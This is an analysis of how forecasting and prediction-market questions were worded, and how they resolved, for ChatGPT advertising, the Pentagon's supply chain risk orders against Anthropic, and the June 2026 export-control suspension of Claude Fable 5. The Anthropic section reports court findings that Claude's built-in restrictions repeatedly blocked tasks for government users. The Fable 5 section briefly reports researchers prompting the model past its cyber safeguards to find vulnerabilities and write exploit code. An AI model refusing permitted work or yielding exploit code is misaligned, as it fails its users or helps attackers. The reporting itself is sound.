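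### The Polymarket rule, clause by clause

Polymarket is a prediction market where a share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. It ran separate contracts on whether ChatGPT would have ads by the end of December 2025, January 2026 and March 2026. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, lists 1,419 traders and $685,000 in trades for the December contract. The December and January contracts resolved No, and the March contract resolved Yes. The December and January rules were identical except for the date.

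The rule covers ads in ChatGPT, in several named models or in any successor, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided the rule by renaming a product. But the rule doesn't define "advertisement". If OpenAI had first taken a commission on products that ChatGPT recommended, traders would have had to argue over whether those recommendations were ads. The February ads were labeled "sponsored", so the missing definition caused no problem.

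The January version covers ads in any successor model "made publicly available by January 31, 2026". Read literally, the deadline applies to the model's release, and the ads could come at any time, but the rest of the rule makes the intention clear enough. Struct's page for the January contract also lists March 31 as the end date, so a trader who didn't read the rule could have bet on the wrong month.

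A release limited to one region, model or group of users qualifies. This clause matters most for the March result, because the February test reached only American adults on two plans. If the rule required ads for all users, the answer would still be No in December 2026, because OpenAI keeps its more expensive plans free of ads.

Closed betas and private tests don't count, and the company must publicly announce that the release is available to the users concerned. The February test counts because OpenAI had announced it and users on the two plans could see the ads. Excluding private tests gives up some lead time, since a trial with a thousand users would be an earlier sign, but outsiders couldn't confirm that such a trial was happening.

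An announcement is not enough under this clause, which settled the January contract because OpenAI announced its plan 15 days before the deadline but began the test nine days after it. Anyone following the news could easily have misjudged the outcome. On January 16, Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, wrote that OpenAI "is starting to test ads", while Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the plan as "a major shift". Traders had evidently read the rule, since a Yes share cost half a cent or less in the last January trades that Struct lists.

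Removing the ads later doesn't change the answer either. If OpenAI had withdrawn them after a week of complaints, the answer would still have been Yes. This rule suits a question about a first step, because the answer is known at once and nobody has to decide how long the ads must run. It would be a poor test of whether OpenAI's business had changed permanently.

The primary resolution source is official information from OpenAI, and the secondary source is a consensus of credible reporting. Relying on a company's own statements to resolve a question about that company is usually risky. The risk was small here because users would have disproved a false statement about ads in ChatGPT within a day by posting screenshots.

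### What each date told a regulator or a competitor

The announcement gave an American privacy regulator 24 days to ask questions before the first ad appeared. OpenAI promised to keep ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from accounts that it believed belonged to minors. It described ads "based on your current conversation", though it also said that users could turn off personalisation. It didn't specify until the test began that it also matched ads to past chats and to how users had responded to earlier ads. This was the most important detail for privacy, and a regulator who stopped following the matter in January would have missed it.

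Digiday noted that by May the ads in the United States were also reaching logged-out users. A promise about minors' accounts doesn't obviously protect children who use ChatGPT without an account. If a regulator's only indicator had been the first release, nothing would have prompted it to look again.

A British regulator would have learned little from a question about ads in Britain, because it could have resolved on August 11, when the ads were already running. The May notice gave three months' warning and the American test gave six. The difference was even larger for the European countries, where OpenAI announced the ads only about a week ahead. Regulators outside a company's home market should probably use the first test in that market as their indicator, even though some products never launch abroad.

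Different competitors would have cared about different dates. The January plan was already useful news for a rival chatbot company like Google, because it showed that the best-known competitor was willing to risk annoying its users. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its own chatbot, Gemini. A firm that sells advertising to small shops had less reason to worry in January. PPC Land reported that the test required each advertiser to commit at least $200,000, and small businesses could not realistically buy ads until the self-service tool opened in May. By the end of August, OpenAI said, small and medium-sized businesses made up a material share of its advertising business.

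### Signs before the test

| Sign | Date | Time before the test | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman calls ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" | 2024 | More than a year | It pointed away from ads |
| The "code red" directive pauses work on ads | December 2, 2025 | 69 days | It showed that the work existed but also that it had stopped |
| Reports say that ChatGPT could favour sponsored content | December 2025 | 6 to 10 weeks | Companies drop many ideas that they discuss internally |
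| OpenAI announces the test | January 16, 2026 | 24 days | The company could still delay or cancel |
| OpenAI hires David Dugan from Meta to run ad sales | March 2026 | None | It came after the test had begun |

Altman's remark that ads were unsettling was almost useless as evidence of whether OpenAI would sell them, because an executive might say the same thing even if he were willing to sell ads when money ran short. OpenAI's expected losses were a better clue. The NYU Stern Center links the change of course to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. But heavy losses are common among AI companies, so an indicator based on them would be on for most of the industry most of the time.

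The directive is harder to judge because the pause was strong evidence that OpenAI was building an advertising product, but also made ads less likely in the next few weeks. A company can't pause work that it hasn't begun. A careful forecaster would have lowered the probability of ads a lot for December and January, and much less for March. This is a good reason to use a deadline ladder, whose prices together imply a forecast of when the event will happen. The December reports, which PPC Land mentions, also pointed towards ads, but they concerned paid influence over the answers themselves, which OpenAI ruled out in January.

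Dugan's appointment shows that a plausible indicator can come too late. A large advertising business needs someone to run it, but OpenAI started with a small test and named its sales chief on March 26, the day it announced the first expansion abroad. Job listings for advertising engineers might appear earlier, though companies also post listings for projects they later abandon.

App code and policy edits can also give early warning of changes at any AI company. Outsiders sometimes find traces of an unreleased feature in an app's code, which can appear months before launch. But developers write a lot of code that never reaches users, so false alarms will be common. Edits to a privacy policy or terms of use should produce fewer false alarms, because lawyers don't usually rewrite a policy for an experiment. However, a company may publish the new policy on the same day as the feature.

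OpenAI promised something "in the coming weeks" on January 16, March 26 and May 7, and delivered every time. The first two deliveries took 24 and 21 days, and the third took at most 96, counting to the log entry that confirmed it. So far, the phrase has reliably signaled delivery but not its timing, although three promises from one company are a small sample.

### Why revenue is harder to settle

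Outsiders can't check a threshold such as "advertising brings in 5% of OpenAI's revenue", though it seems closer to the shift than any launch date. OpenAI is a private company and discloses advertising revenue when it chooses, usually at a round number, such as $100 million a year in March and $1 billion in August. Between such disclosures, an executive told reporters that advertising revenue had grown more than 25% since the start of August, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*, but growth figures like that don't establish the dollar amount.

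The lack of an announcement is also hard to interpret. FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue be as of December 31, 2026?* gives a median forecast of about $1.8 billion. FutureSearch reasoned that OpenAI likes to publicise milestones, so the lack of a $2 billion announcement by mid-November "strongly implies" that the rate had not doubled since August. Friar then said that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays, so it had either doubled by mid-November or did so soon after, without an announcement.

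All these figures are run rates, which extend the revenue of a recent period to a full year. Companies may base a run rate on a quarter, a month or even a single day, and *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its own. A run rate of $3 billion requires $250 million of revenue if it is based on a month, but only $8.2 million if it is based on a day, which could be an unusually busy one such as Cyber Monday. FutureSearch sensibly defines the rate as December's revenue multiplied by 12, but December's revenue still has to come from OpenAI.

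A run rate is also a poor guide to revenue for the full year. If the rate climbed steadily between the figures OpenAI disclosed and stays at $3 billion through December, advertising will bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026, compared with the $2.5 billion OpenAI had told investors to expect.

The denominator, OpenAI's total revenue, is just as uncertain. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The gap came from accounting, not a fall in sales. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, OpenAI's rival Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, and had produced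 the larger figure so that investors could compare the two companies. It gave investors both figures for the same month, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, published by KSL.

FutureSearch's *What percentage of OpenAI/ChatGPT's total revenue will come from advertising?* allows a third denominator, ChatGPT's revenue alone, if OpenAI reports it separately. Consumer revenue is less than half of the company's total, so this would at least double the share. The table uses an assumed $25 billion for ChatGPT and keeps the other two totals at their autumn levels, which is reasonable because Forlini reports that the $50 billion figure had barely moved by the end of November.

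| Annual rate of advertising revenue | Share of $50 billion | Share of $70 billion | Share of $25 billion (ChatGPT only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion (before the holidays) | 4% | 2.9% | 8% |
| $3 billion (after Cyber Monday) | 6% | 4.3% | 12% |

A question with a 5% threshold would resolve Yes in three of these six cells and No in the other three, so forecasters would largely be predicting an accounting choice. If calculated from the estimated $0.9 billion for all of 2026 and OpenAI's projection of about $35 billion in total revenue, the share would be lower still, at about 2.6%.

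OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and audited accounts would specify the period covered and how revenue is counted. But they might not show advertising separately, because the company could report it with subscriptions as consumer revenue.

### Four indicators, from first sign to dependence

The following indicators could apply to any company with a chatbot. For a real question, the author would add a start date and at least one deadline to each row.

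| Step | What counts as Yes | When OpenAI reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The company states in writing that it will show paid ads to users of its chatbot | January 16, 2026 |
| Public test | Members of the public in at least one country see ads in the chatbot that another business has paid for | February 9, 2026 |
| Open sale | Businesses in at least ten countries can buy ads without going through sales staff, and the chatbot has carried ads for at least 180 days without a break | By the end of August 2026 |
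| Dependence | Advertising supplies at least 20% of the company's total revenue in a completed financial year, according to its audited accounts | Not yet |

A statement that the company is "considering" ads does not count as a plan. Someone who needs more than a few weeks' notice could also accept two news organisations quoting an internal document. That might have brought the date forward to December 2025, but with more false alarms. The definition of the public test uses Polymarket's clauses on limited releases, private trials and later removal. If the company stayed silent, dated screenshots from two news organisations would be enough to confirm the test. The 180-day requirement in the third row excludes an experiment that the company soon abandons.

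The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but it is well above the 12% that the most generous calculation gives today, so changing the denominator alone could not trigger the indicator now. It is also below the 36% that, according to FutureSearch, OpenAI has projected to investors for 2030.

The first three steps predict advertising much better than they predict dependence on it. OpenAI has taken all three, yet FutureSearch's median forecast for August 2028 is that ads will supply 8% of the company's revenue, with only a one-in-ten chance of 23% or more. A regulator could reasonably inspect the ads after the public test, but should wait for better evidence before assuming that advertisers have leverage over the company.

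If the accounts don't show advertising separately, the fourth question should be void, because resolving it No would mean treating missing information as evidence of independence. A substitute is whether OpenAI keeps its January promise to always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. Any subscriber could check this. Breaking the promise would suggest that OpenAI badly needed more money from advertisers, though possibly because the existing ads were bringing in too little.

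## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic: one label, two legal orders

Users could see each step of OpenAI's move into advertising. The Pentagon's ban on the AI company Anthropic is harder to follow because officials and reporters used one label, "supply chain risk", for two separate legal orders. The Pentagon issued both on March 3, 2026, but a judge struck one down in August and an appeals court upheld the other in September. Anyone forecasting the removal of "the designation" therefore needed to know which order the term referred to.

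### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon fires without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

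*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X.

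According to Judge Lin's summary in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that the military, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would work when needed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

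Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the company also argued that it could not control its models in classified settings. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

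The evidence supports Anthropic's position that it could not interfere with Claude during an operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government later shifted its argument to the risk of sabotage in new versions. But the Pentagon could still reasonably worry about depending on Claude. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. One incident that the government cited, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

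Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The legal dispute was over whether it could also declare Anthropic a security risk.

### What the label covers

Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the head of the Pentagon may exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, the head of an agency may bar the agency's contracts with a supplier and any subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

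Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 concerns "any person" and includes the risk that this person will "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under section 4713, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in a federal district court in California. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that the two designations were separate and rested on different laws.

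The posts by Trump and Hegseth also contained orders of their own, which makes four orders in all:

| Order | What it restricted | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's post, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Judge Lin has forbidden agencies to carry it out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Judge Lin has set this ban aside |
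| Designation under § 3252, March 3 | Anthropic's part in the Pentagon's national security systems | Judge Lin has set it aside |
| Determination under § 4713, March 3 | Contracts with the Pentagon and subcontracts on its work | In force |

Taken literally, Hegseth's post would stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. But *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told Judge Lin that contractors could use Claude for other customers. The lawyers also accepted that, under the section 3252 designation, a contractor could use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system. An indicator based on Hegseth's words would therefore have recorded a much broader ban than the one the lawyers defended.

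### Two courts, opposite rulings

Judge Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order*, issued on March 26 and effective a week later, barred the government from enforcing either post or the section 3252 designation "pending final resolution" of the case. On April 3 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, restored other agencies' access to Claude.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 determination while it considered Anthropic's other case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges expressed no view on whether the ban was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but thought it worse to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war. The Pentagon could then enforce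 the section 4713 designation but not the other one.

Judge Lin gave her full ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk in section 3252. She cited a March 4 email as evidence that the security concern was a pretext. Michael sent it to Anthropic the day after the designation, saying they were "very close here" on a contract. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she then set the designation aside and refused to delay her order by a week.

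On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the section 4713 case. The majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the statute to cover hostile acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling treats openly agreed licence terms like sabotage.

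The wording of the two laws explains only part of this disagreement. A company might be a "person" who could "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without being an "adversary" under section 3252. But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted.

Either result could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak evidence without a count of the rehearing requests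 the court refused. The government's appeal against the March injunction in California was still open in October.

### The Polymarket rule, date by date

The rule for Polymarket's *Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation removed by...?* refers to a single designation, although Hegseth made two determinations. The market resolves Yes if a "competent authority" rescinds, withdraws or nullifies the designation. Rulings that "strike down or invalidate the designation as unlawful" count, but orders that "only temporarily block, stay, or enjoin" it do not. Executive actions that let agencies use Claude despite the label don't count either. The rule dates the designation to March 5, although Hegseth announced it on February 27, made both determinations on March 3, and notified Anthropic on March 4.

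Suppose a contract with this wording had run all year:

| Date | Event | Answer under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | Judge Lin suspends the § 3252 designation | No, because the order is temporary |
| April 3 | Other agencies regain access to Claude | No, because the label remains |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the § 4713 determination | No, as it would have been if the court had agreed |
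| August 27 | Judge Lin sets the § 3252 designation aside | Yes or No |
| September 3 | Michael says that Anthropic is still a designated risk | No new legal act |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 determination | No for this order, but the August ruling stands |

A trader arguing for Yes in August could quote the rule almost word for word, because a judge had struck down a designation as unlawful. Press coverage, the rule's primary resolution source, also supported Yes. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Judge Lin had voided the label.

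A trader arguing for No could cite the designation's effect. The rule describes the designation as barring the Pentagon and its contractors from working with Anthropic, and the section 4713 determination still barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's contracts and subcontracts. Michael wrote on September 3 that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it "back on the right side". *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) noted that the company was still fighting a separate designation in the D.C. Circuit.

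The two traders could also argue about the rule's phrase "a final court ruling". Lawyers often call a ruling final when it ends the case in one court, even if the loser can appeal. Other readers might take it to mean that no appeal is left. The lawyers' meaning fits better because the rule contrasts final rulings with temporary ones. So the government's plan to appeal would not have prevented a Yes.

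Yes is closer to the contract's text, but most traders probably wanted to know whether the ban was over, and on balance No answers that better. If Polymarket had settled such a contract as Yes on August 27, it would have done so 29 days before the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban.

News reports could not have settled the matter, because "blacklist" can mean either order. The headline of Weinger (2026), *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, suggests No under the rule, but the article suggests Yes because it says the judge had "struck down" the blacklisting. A month later, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) was just as accurate. The headline of ABC News' *Federal appeals court declines to block Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic* (2026) concerns the September decision but would also fit the April one. Specialist sources can be wrong too. The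 summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes Judge Henderson as arguing that Anthropic met the definition of a risk, the opposite of her view. The courts' orders would be a safer resolution source.

The problem was visible months earlier. On April 8, Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the D.C. Circuit had refused to halt the label and mentioned that a judge in another case had blocked the government.

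### A contract instead of a label

A separate prediction market, listed on the site Accrue as *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?*, would resolve to Yes only if the two reached a commercial agreement by April 30, 2026, for Pentagon employees to use Anthropic's models. An official announcement was enough, even if the agreement took effect later. Use during the phase-out period did not count, nor did a place on a list of approved suppliers. A ruling that the designation was unlawful did not count either, unless the Pentagon reinstated its contract with Anthropic or signed a new one.

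That last clause avoids the August problem. Judge Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, so the label could disappear without a deal. The two sides could also reach a deal while the label was still in place, as Michael evidently thought they might when he emailed on March 4.

But the deal market's criteria were also hard to apply. Judge Lin cites news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so its staff are arguably Pentagon employees. Anthropic was also doing related security work at no cost to national security customers, and free access might not be a "commercial agreement". A trader would have needed to see the terms of access, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish.

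The deal market is a useful indicator for a rival that wants to know whether the Pentagon is buying from Anthropic again. A defence contractor that builds on Claude should watch the section 4713 determination, because that is the order that keeps Anthropic out of subcontracts.

### A removal question that names the order

For that contractor, a better removal question might read:

> **Will the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 end before July 1, 2027?** The determination of March 3, 2026 bars Anthropic from the Pentagon's contracts and from subcontracts on its work. The question resolves Yes if three conditions all hold for 30 days in a row, starting on or after January 1, 2027 and ending before July 1, 2027 (Washington time). First, the Pentagon has withdrawn the whole determination in writing, or a court has set it aside in a judgment that decides the case. Second, no court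 has suspended or reversed that judgment, though an appeal may be pending. Third, no other written order from the Pentagon, under any law, bars its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on all of the Pentagon's work or on its national security systems. A temporary court order, a waiver for particular offices or a decision to rehear the case does not end the determination. Yes does not require a new contract with Anthropic. The sources are the courts' published orders and the Pentagon's written notices. If they show no replacement ban, the question is resolved as if there is none. If they do not show by July 15, 2027 that the determination has ended, the question resolves No.

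The 30-day period is a compromise between waiting for all appeals to end and accepting a judgment as soon as it is issued. Appeals might not end until years after contractors had gone back to Claude, and a higher court could suspend a new judgment the next day.

The clause on rehearing is meant to prevent a likely misunderstanding. When the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear a case, it normally cancels the earlier judgment. Journalists might then report that the court had thrown out the ruling for the Pentagon, even though the ban would still be in force.

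The last condition covers the practical effect. Without it, the answer would be Yes even if the Pentagon withdrew the determination and issued an equivalent ban the same day. A matching question about section 3252 would have stayed at No after the August ruling, because the section 4713 determination still barred Anthropic from subcontracts on the Pentagon's work. The condition also excludes other kinds of government action, such as the export-control order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

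### What could have warned of the ban

The best early sign was a public directive. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses even if they were lawful, so one side had to give way or the Pentagon had to buy elsewhere. The directive came 49 days before Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

It was a much better warning that Anthropic would lose Pentagon business than that the company would be designated a risk. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms usually just switches suppliers. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

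Suppose, with invented figures, that on January 8 an analyst saw a 20% chance that the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic within six months and a 0.5% chance that it would designate the company. If the directive has a likelihood ratio of 3 for both outcomes, it would raise the first chance to about 43% but the second only to about 1.5%.

Hegseth's ultimatum on February 24 was far stronger evidence, but it gave only three days' notice. Even then the outcome was uncertain, because he had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude. A contractor would prepare very differently for such an order than for a ban on Claude.

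An indicator that combined the directive with a refusal would probably have worked better than either sign alone:

> A government department makes a contract term compulsory for all its AI suppliers, and within 90 days a current supplier refuses it. The refusal counts if the supplier announces it or if two news organisations independently report it.

If the indicator counted only an announcement, it would have resolved on February 26, one day before the ban. News reports citing "people familiar with the matter" had outlined the disagreement in January and February, so accepting them could have added weeks of warning. It would also produce more false alarms, because people leak accounts of a refusal to gain an advantage in negotiations that later succeed.

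Customers also needed different amounts of notice depending on which order affected them. On March 5 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so a contractor that needed three months to change models could have waited for the ban before starting. Agencies that followed Trump's post moved faster. On February 27 the General Services Administration told other agencies that it was immediately suspending all Anthropic models on its platform. A supplier to those agencies would have needed to act on the January directive.

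### What counts as a ban on DeepSeek

Forecasters had to ask which law a ban on Anthropic rested on, but for the Chinese company DeepSeek they had to ask what governments had banned. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and Texas prohibited the app on government-issued devices that month. In February, Australia told government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. Neither order stopped the public from using the chatbot at home.

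The question "Did South Korea ban DeepSeek in February 2025?" could fairly resolve either way. The word "ban" could refer to two events that month. Early in the month, the defence ministry blocked DeepSeek on its internet-connected computers. Later, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country after the data protection regulator intervened, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed in April.

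Purchases need separate wording because DeepSeek publishes its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so other companies can run its models on their own servers. An office could block DeepSeek's app and website but still buy software that an American contractor had built on a DeepSeek model.

| What the question covers | What counts as Yes | What staff or suppliers could still do |
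| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | The government forbids staff to install or use DeepSeek's app on devices that it issues | Use the chatbot on their own phones |
| Networks | The government orders its offices to block DeepSeek's website and services on their networks | Use a DeepSeek model that another company hosts |
| Purchases | The government forbids its offices to buy products that contain any DeepSeek model, whoever runs it | Try a free version, unless another rule forbids it |

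The Pentagon's order against Anthropic belongs in the last row. A contractor's engineers could keep Claude on their laptops for work with other customers, but Anthropic could not be a subcontractor on the Pentagon's work.

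## The government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic restricted the military and its contractors but left the public free to use Claude. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a government order led the company to switch the model off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In May, anyone writing an indicator for such an event would have had no known earlier case to base it on.

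### An order about foreigners and a shutdown for everyone

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Kalshi, a prediction market that also publishes news, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called US officials about the finding on June 11.

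Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the next day, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

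On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, with a new filter to block the technique Amazon had found.

### Three questions from May

Suppose three people had each written a question in May to catch an event like this.

The first question is "Will the US ban an AI model?" DW and Fortune (2026) both called the order a ban, which would have supported resolving the question Yes. But the order didn't cover Americans, and the question doesn't specify whom a ban must cover. It also doesn't specify who must impose the ban. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the question might have resolved Yes before anyone forecast it. Whoever resolved it would have had to choose a meaning for "ban" after the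 event.

"Will an agency order a model withdrawn?" is clearer about the actor and the act. The answer is No if "withdrawn" means withdrawn from everyone, because the directive did not order a general public shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. A forecaster who wanted a Yes could cite the headline of *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026), which attributes the global shutdown to the order itself, or argue that the order withdrew the model from most of the world's population. The question would have had a clear answer if it had specified "from all users" (No) or "from any group of users" (Yes).

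The question "Will a leading model become unavailable to the US public for seven days after government action?" resolves Yes on June 19. Writing it did not require guessing that officials would use export controls, or that the company would be unable to sort its users by nationality. For an unprecedented event, describing what people would lose is usually easier than predicting which law a government would use to take it away.

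This question still has two weak words. "Leading" has no definition, and "after" would count a model that a company retired for ordinary reasons a month after a Senate hearing. The question could also miss a repeat of the same order. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic has since shown that it has the technical means to separate groups of users, so next time it might block only foreigners and the answer would stay at No. A stronger version might read:

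> **Will US government action take a leading AI model away from the US public for seven days before July 1, 2027?** The question resolves Yes if Anthropic, Google or OpenAI stops offering a qualifying model to the US public for at least 168 hours in a row, starting on or after January 1, 2027 and ending before July 1, 2027 (UTC). A model qualifies if it was on general sale and its developer had described it as the most capable model it sold to the public. The government action can be an order, a letter or an informal request, under any law or none, and need not mention American users. Technical failures and routine retirements do not count. A return with different filters ends the period if the company says the underlying model is the same. The company or a named official must have said in writing by July 15, 2027 that the government action was a reason for the withdrawal. Otherwise, the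 question resolves No.

The question defines "leading" by naming three companies rather than using a public ranking of models, because Fable 5 was on sale for only three days and a ranking might not have listed it in time. This excludes newcomers, which seems acceptable for a question that lasts six months. The seven-day minimum excludes ordinary outages but delays the warning by a week. The developers Mills describes, who found automated work frozen mid-task on June 12, would need a version that resolves after 24 hours.

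The formal order needs a separate question: "Will a US agency order a developer to deny any group of users a model that is already on general sale?" This would have resolved Yes on June 12. If a company gave in to a phone call without a formal order, only the question about access would resolve Yes. If a company received an order and managed to block only foreigners, only the question about the order would. Asking both questions therefore separates informal pressure from formal control, which matters to anyone watching for a shift towards governments deciding who may use AI models.

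### The market rule for the return

Questions were easier to write after June 12, because writers knew the company, the model and the order. Polymarket's rule, which appears in Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, still had to define what counted as the same model, public access and restoration.

A model qualified if its name was "Claude Fable 5" or "Claude Mythos", or if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that it was the model released on June 9. Anthropic's older Opus models, which stayed available throughout, did not count. Because the rule accepted "Claude Mythos X", a completely new model with that name would have produced a Yes while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The rule also ignored filters. The Fable 5 that returned sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and, by Anthropic's account, flags harmless coding requests more often than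 before. That hardly matters for deciding whether the suspension ended, but a security firm might find that it still couldn't use the model for the tasks it needed.

The rule counted an open beta or a rolling waitlist as public access, but excluded any form of private access. It also accepted the name Mythos 5, and that model returned to selected organisations on June 26. Without the exclusion, a trader could have claimed a Yes several days early.

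Polymarket's question would also have counted a return for Americans only. According to Mantic (2026), a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, would not have counted a return that excluded foreign customers. Both rules are reasonable, but a software company in Berlin that followed Polymarket's price would have been tracking an event that could happen without restoring its own access.

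The market's rule for restoration required an announcement and a working model, much like the rule for ads in ChatGPT. A version name on Anthropic's website counted as an announcement, unless it was a labelling error or a placeholder. The rule did not require every sales channel to reopen. On July 1 Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible", so some business customers may have regained access after the market's condition was met.

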